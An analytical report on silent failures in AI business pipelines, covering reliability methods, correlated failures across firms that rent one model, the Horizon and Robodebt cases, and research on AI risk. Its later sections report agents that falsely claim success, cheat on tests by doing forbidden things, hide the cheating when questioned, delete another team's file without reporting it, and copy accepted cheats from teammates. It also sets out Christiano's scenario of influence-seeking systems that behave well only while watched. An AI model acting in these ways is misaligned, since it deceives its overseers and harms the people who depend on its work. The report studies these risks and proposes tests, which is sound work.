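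The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models, all clearly more accurate than their predecessors. Reliability improved slightly in customer service, but on general assistant tasks GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. The scoreboard listed no newer models in late November 2026. Google's test of easy questions, described earlier, suggests that the gap between accuracy and reliability persists in more recent models.

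Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection that a good enough model would be reliable anyway, but only for a model that never fails. If a model sometimes fails, failures that always affect the same supplier's invoices are easier to handle than scattered ones, because the firm can send those invoices to a clerk.

### Failure modes and records of repairs

Reliability engineers don't wait for each failure to happen. In a failure mode and effects analysis, they list the ways in which each part of a system can fail, with the likely cause, the sign that would reveal it and the control that would prevent or limit it. Pan, Hong and Xie adapt the method to AI systems. For the invoice pipeline, a short version might look like this:

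| Failure | Typical cause | Sign | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong digit in the amount | Smudge or unusual typeface | Sum check fails; two readings differ | Cropped scan beside the amount; payment cap |
| Invented date | Required field, date missing from scan | Audit finds no date on the original | "Unknown" as a permitted value |
| Surcharge wrongly accepted | Model step has no scan | Share of accepted mismatches rises | Scan for that step; fixed limit on surcharges |
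| Same invoice paid twice | Retry after a lost reply | Two transfers on the bank statement | Idempotency key |
| One supplier misread every time | New layout | Layout not seen before | Clerk checks the first few |
| Many suppliers misread at once | Model update or server bug | Daily fixed cases fail | Pinned version; payments held in a queue |

Pan, Hong and Xie decide which row to work on first by multiplying the probability of a violation by its expected severity. If 30 misread digits a month cost €200 each, the total is €6,000 a month. A server bug that strikes every two years and adds 140 wrong invoices before anyone notices costs €28,000, or about €1,200 a month, so the misread digits should come first. But the €28,000 would fall due all at once, which could be the greater danger for a small firm.

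When a failure occurs, the firm needs to keep a record of it open until the repair is shown to work. Engineers call a system for doing this a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system (FRACAS). The entry for the €4,750 invoice would list the overpayment, its cause, the versions in use and the repair, such as adding the scan to the mismatch step's input. It would also list how many invoices the pipeline handled before and after the repair, because the firm can't tell from error counts alone whether anything improved.

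Pan, Hong and Xie demonstrate this with Californian tests of self-driving cars from December 2017 to November 2019. They counted disengagements, the times a car left autonomous mode. Waymo had the most, with 224, and Zoox had 58. But Waymo's cars drove much further, so they had only 0.083 disengagements per 1,000 miles, compared with 0.593 for Zoox.

They then examined whether the companies were improving. Waymo's disengagement rate seemed to fall by about 2% a month, and a standard calculation, which treats disengagements as independent, seemed to give weak evidence of progress. But the monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if disengagements were independent. Once they corrected for this, the fall could have been due to chance. Cruise's rate fell by 7% a month and Pony AI's by 14%, and both results held after the correction. Invoice errors also come in clusters, for instance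 when one supplier sends thirty invoices on the same day, so the audit figures above are somewhat too optimistic.

Random audits are a poor way to confirm a repair. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a repair had halved an error rate of 0.4%, the firm would have to audit about 11,700 invoices from before the repair and another 11,700 from after it. At 50 invoices a week, each set would take four and a half years. The firm can better test the repair by rerunning the invoices that failed and others from the same supplier, then rerunning the whole regression set to check that the repair hasn't broken something else.

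Pan, Hong and Xie concede that nobody yet has the field data to show how far such practices reduce failures in AI systems. Their most useful rule for a firm that rents its models is that evidence expires when a component changes. If the invoice firm replaces its extraction model, it can no longer rely on its old error rate, its confidence thresholds, its estimate of how many wrong amounts pass the checks, or its measurement of how often the second reading repeats the first one's mistakes. The tests of the payment cap and the idempotency key remain valid because neither depends on the model.

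## Whether silent failures could become a safety problem

The controls described so far mostly protect the firm that pays for them. If a pipeline overpays someone by €720, the firm bears the loss and can decide how much to spend on preventing the next one. Silent failures become a safety problem if they seriously harm people outside the firm who can't easily undo the damage, or if they affect so many firms at once that nobody is left to step in. A hospital pipeline that drops an allergy from a patient's summary could seriously harm that patient. Even small errors could become a safety problem if a payroll service underpaid the staff of thousands of employers in the same week.

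### Many firms, one model

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a bad month, in which a pipeline makes many errors that nobody notices. On average, ten firms a month are affected. If the bad months are independent, the number almost always falls between 1 and 20. If they all come from faults in one model that every firm rents, no firm is affected in 99 months out of 100, and all 1,000 are affected in the remaining month. Each firm faces the same risk in both cases, so no firm has a reason of its own to care whether the bad months are independent.

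Correlation leaves the average at ten but, as with votes, multiplies the variance by $1+(N-1)\rho$, where $N$ is now the number of firms. For the 1,000 firms, a correlation of 0.3 raises the standard deviation from 3 to 55. Hatmi applies the same formula to employees who consult the same AI and uses it to simulate a company of 200 people. In the simulation, average errors fall by 38%, but the worst quarterly losses rise by 56%. The formula doesn't depend on the simulation's assumptions, but those percentages do, including the assumption that a crisis occurs in 8% of quarters.

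Nobody has measured how strongly failures at different firms are correlated. The experiments on voting showed that copies of one model mostly fail on the same tasks, and Bhardwaj and colleagues note that a 2026 report by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues lists this as a known concern. But those experiments gave both copies the same task, whereas two firms process different documents with different instructions. A weakness in reading one typeface affects only the firms whose suppliers use it, though a fault on the provider's servers could affect all of its customers at once.

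Shared errors can also concentrate harm on particular people. Suppose five employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, all five reject the same qualified applicant in one case in 100,000. If they all use one model that always errs on the same people, all five reject one qualified applicant in ten. Each employer's own audit would show a 10% error rate in both cases. Using different vendors may not fully solve this, since Hatmi cites research in which five large language models showed very similar biases across 361,000 résumés.

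The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators in the G20 countries, warned in November 2024 that common AI models and data sources could make lending, pricing and trading more alike across firms. In a survey that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published the same month, the three most common model providers accounted for 44% of all the providers British financial firms named. Only 2% of the uses in that survey made decisions fully autonomously, which limited how far an error could spread without a person seeing it. Both figures are two years old, and adoption has grown a great deal since.

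Hatmi's example of a shared failure is the July 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 78 minutes and cost Fortune 500 firms an estimated $5.4 billion. It shows how widely one supplier's mistake can spread, but the failure was very obvious, and engineers began repairs the same day. The server bugs that degraded Claude's answers for weeks in 2025 are closer to a silent failure.

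When many firms share a failure, each holds evidence of it, so they could detect it sooner by pooling their audits. The invoice firm that audits 50 invoices a week took almost four weeks on average to notice a rise in errors from 0.4% to 2%. If 1,000 such firms had the same problem and pooled their audits, they would check 10,000 invoices a day and find about 200 errors on the first day instead of the usual 40. Firms would have to share results that they normally keep private. The public complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026 were a crude version of this pooling.

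### Fast actions, slow discovery and missing staff

Software can act on thousands of cases before anyone checks one. In the documented incidents that stayed silent, people took between five and eleven weeks to discover the problem. If a benefits agency decides 20,000 claims a week, gets 2% wrong and finds out after eight weeks, it will have made 3,200 wrong decisions. Halving the delay would prevent as many wrong decisions as halving the error rate, and may be easier.

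The harm can continue after the failure is discovered if the agency can't stop using the pipeline. Someone has to decide the next week's 20,000 claims, and the people who used to do it may have left or forgotten how. Hatmi cites Lisanne Bainbridge's point, made about industrial automation four decades ago, that taking people out of a control loop erodes the skill they need to step back in. Hatmi's simulation assumes that average skill falls by about a sixth over five years, but I know of no measurement of this decline for office pipelines.

 

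In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano says that people who deploy an AI system today usually have to understand it quite well, but that AI may take over this work too. A firm would then have nobody who knows how its pipeline works. A firm can easily test how much it depends on the pipeline by switching it off for a day and seeing whether the staff can keep up.

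### What keeps most failures small

Firms have good reason to fix errors that cost them money, and the invoice firm will eventually notice if it overpays its suppliers. That incentive is weaker when someone else bears the loss. With the error rate, catch rate and review cost used in the cost rule for human review, checking every case pays only if a missed error costs the organisation more than $857. A wrongly refused benefit could cost a claimant several thousand dollars and save the agency money. Appeals, fines and lawsuits can shift the claimant's loss onto the agency, but only if the claimant discovers the error and has the means to contest it.

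Models are becoming more accurate, but firms may respond by giving them more work. If the error rate halves and the number of cases triples, the number of errors rises by 50%. The new cases may also be more serious, because a firm that trusts its model with invoices will be tempted to trust it with contracts.

Most known failures do little damage. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports by users whose AI agents misbehaved. A language model rated the harm as negligible in 41% of them, minor in 38%, significant in 17% and severe, meaning irreversible or critical, in 3.4%. Nobody verified the reports, and like press coverage they favour dramatic failures and omit those nobody noticed. The project's essay argues that losses are small because people still give these models only small tasks. That is plausible, and it means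 current damage is a poor guide to future damage.

### Horizon and Robodebt

Ordinary software has always failed silently and society has coped, which is another reason for calm, although two well-documented cases suggest that it sometimes coped very badly.

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. The sub-postmasters who ran the branches had to cover any shortfall it showed, and some of the shortfalls did not exist. In 2015, for example, Horizon recorded a single £8,000 transfer four times at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, which left a false discrepancy of £24,000. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data, and the Post Office had brought most of the prosecutions itself. The Post Office insisted for years that the system was robust. English courts presumed that a computer had worked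 properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the sub-postmasters could not get the records that would have provided it. The High Court ruled in December 2019 that Horizon's bugs could cause false shortfalls, and Parliament overturned convictions in bulk in 2024.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and divided it evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. If someone earns A$26,000 in six months, loses the job, and then truthfully reports no income during six months on benefits, averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. The person then falsely appears to have hidden A$13,000, even though the arithmetic is correct. Recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. The government claimed about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people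 before it conceded that such debts had no legal basis. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel".

Neither system contained a language model, so these cases support the claim that silent failures are an old problem, though not that the problem is harmless. People complained about both systems from early on, but the institutions treated the output as proof and dismissed the complaints as excuses. The institutions also had little incentive to look for the errors, because the errors brought in money. Better monitoring would not have helped much while managers were unwilling to believe the results.

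Robodebt applied one written rule to everyone, so lawyers could challenge the rule itself. A language model's wrong decision may not recur when someone repeats the request, and it can come with a fluent explanation that applies only to that claimant. That would make it harder to prove that thousands of people had the same complaint. However, a model can read a letter explaining that the claimant lost a job in January, information that the averaging formula ignored.

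### Industrial accidents or wrong goals

Researchers disagree about what a serious AI failure would look like. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a "correlated automation failure". Society comes to depend on automated systems, and then a war, cyberattack or natural disaster creates conditions that some of them were not trained for. Those systems fail, which moves conditions even further from what the others were trained for, and the failures cascade.

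Besides honest errors, Christiano expects training to produce some systems that seek influence for themselves and behave well only while doing so brings them influence. They would stop behaving well in a crisis. Christiano says this separates the scenario from an ordinary accident, because the influence-seeking systems would still be there afterwards. A business pipeline with no agent has no obvious way to behave like that, but it could contribute to the cascade of failures. After a flood, for example, an insurer's claims pipeline would receive unusual documents in unusual numbers just when staff had the least time to check them.

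Christiano's post also describes a slower failure, in which institutions optimise what they can measure, such as reported crime instead of actual crime. A pipeline judged by how many invoices it processes without complaint is a small example, because its silent failures count as successes.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, expect failures more like industrial accidents, caused by unpredictable misbehaviour and not by the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They split a model's error into bias, which is the part that recurs on every run, and variance, which is the part that changes between runs:

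$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Their measure of "error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is high when errors are random and low when they are systematic. In their coding experiment, a program passes or fails each test. If it passes a given test with probability $p$, the average squared error is $1-p$, the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$. Dividing the variance by the error gives an incoherence of $p$. A test that the model fails in 5% of runs therefore has an incoherence of 95%, and one that it fails every time has an incoherence of zero.

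Hägele and colleagues ran 2025 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, at least 30 times on most questions. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance between attempts. This held even when comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question, which had similar accuracy. Model size had a mixed effect. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were, if anything, less consistent.

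This result is less reassuring for business pipelines than the headline finding. Voting does not remove systematic errors, and these can recur wherever firms use the same model on similar documents. Reading an invoice is a short, easy task, so if the Qwen3 pattern holds more widely, better models would make fewer errors in such steps, but a larger share of the remaining errors would be systematic. Calling a failure an industrial accident also doesn't indicate how much harm to expect, since industrial accidents can be catastrophes, as the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal was.

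RobertM's essay *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* sharply criticized the paper for using a technical definition of incoherence that differs from the word's ordinary meaning. Under that definition, a model that almost never fails can score as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent. In replies to the essay, the researchers agreed that some of their wording overstated the implications, especially in the blog post, which they revised. They defended the measurements and argued that scattered failures would still be safer than failures that all push towards one goal.

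*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for the link between variance and long reasoning. For some questions, a long argument may be able to justify more answers than a short one can. The variance would then come from the questions, and the experiment can't rule this out.

Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, describes what he or she sees as an overlooked problem, in which outputs stay consistent and pass every check while drifting away from reality. This covers much of what this report calls silent failure. Kinne cites a study of almost 1,000 AI medical devices cleared in the United States, in which 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation. These early recalls suggest that the approval process missed faults, but they are weak evidence of drift because the faults may have been there from the start. Kinne also founded a company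 that sells a method for detecting drift.

### When an agent reports success that did not happen

Some silent failures may be learned behavior rather than honest errors. When a refund agent writes that it has issued a refund but the database shows none, the model may have lost track of what it did. It may instead have learned in training that claiming success earns a good score even when the claim is false, and the log would look the same.

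If a model has learned to pass checks by exploiting their flaws instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking, its errors will be concentrated where the checks are weakest. A stricter check may only change the form of those errors. Ordinary errors don't adapt to checks in this way.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. The UK's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that every model it tested sometimes cheated in its cybersecurity tests by doing something out of scope or explicitly forbidden. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that the models often did not admit it when questioned. CyberScoop quotes the institute as saying that the models often did not mention the cheating in their written reasoning either.

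Silent failures could be a safety problem even when the model has no plan to deceive. *Why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, reports that models that misrepresent their work often reason only that they should now summarise what they have done. It also reports that models that cheat more on tasks tend to invent more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use software that does not exist. The post treats this as weak evidence that models have a general habit of producing whatever looks like a good answer. If that is right, the line between an honest error and a dishonest one may be less sharp in a model than in a person.

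How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security firm Gray Swan in December 2026, tests agents in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives further results, from 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

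The uncertainty ranges are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so small gaps between models mean little. The scenarios also give agents an opportunity to cheat, which many business tasks do not, and Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself. But the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large for any of this to explain. It shows that capable models need not cheat often, and that a firm that picks a model on price alone could do very badly.

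Cheating can also spread. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program that would face several tests, including a faulty one that every correct program failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past that test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed that test, or report the fault.

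Among agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when working alone, and 94% cheated when a shared record showed a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted". An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. The agents may have taken the record as permission to cheat, but it also contained code that passed a test no honest program could pass.

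Vaid then built twelve networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% within three further rounds. Warnings from honest agents held the share to 12%. All 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem. But in a smaller experiment that kept agents in one conversation, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had started with an empty record.

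Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so these results don't show that cheating spreads through ordinary businesses. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, and it reported the fault in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. However, Vaid cites other research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than the OpenAI model it was compared with.

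Still, a business can create the same problem by accident. A form that requires a date when the invoice has none rejects every honest answer, just as the faulty test did. If the firm also shows the model previously accepted invoices as examples, an invented date among them could lead the model to invent dates in later calls. Vaid did not test this, but accepting "unknown" as an answer should help here too. Among agents that saw no teammate's work, 30 of 68 cheated when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and 4 of 68 cheated without that sentence. Prompts that stress passing the check may therefore be a risk in themselves.

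### Signs that would favour each side

Much of this disagreement turns on facts that firms, regulators or researchers could observe.

| What to observe | Suggests a contained quality problem | Suggests a safety problem |
|---|---|---|
| Errors across firms | Fall on different cases at different times | Rise together after a provider's change |
| Discovery | Firms' own checks find most errors within days | Customers or reporters find them after months |
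| Who bears the loss | Mostly the firm that made the error | Mostly people with no practical way to appeal |
| Manual fallback | Staff can run the process for a week | Nobody can take over |
| False reports by agents | As common for failure as for success, and unaffected by checking | Nearly always claim success, and fall only when the agent expects a check |
| Cheating rates | Fall in cheap models as well as the best ones | Fall in tests but not in audited work |

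The row on false reports is the easiest to test. A firm could give an agent the same tasks twice, telling it in only one run that code will compare its report with the database, but making the comparison in both. If the agent merely loses track of its work, the warning should make little difference. A large drop in false reports would suggest that they depend on whether the agent expects to be checked, although a warning might also make an honest agent more careful. Counting errors in the completed work, as well as in the report, would help to separate these explanations.

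Errors across firms are harder to study because no single firm has the data. Regulators could ask banks or insurers that use the same model to run it on a common set of test cases and report which cases it gets wrong. The results would give the first direct estimate of the correlation $\rho$, on which the case for concern depends.
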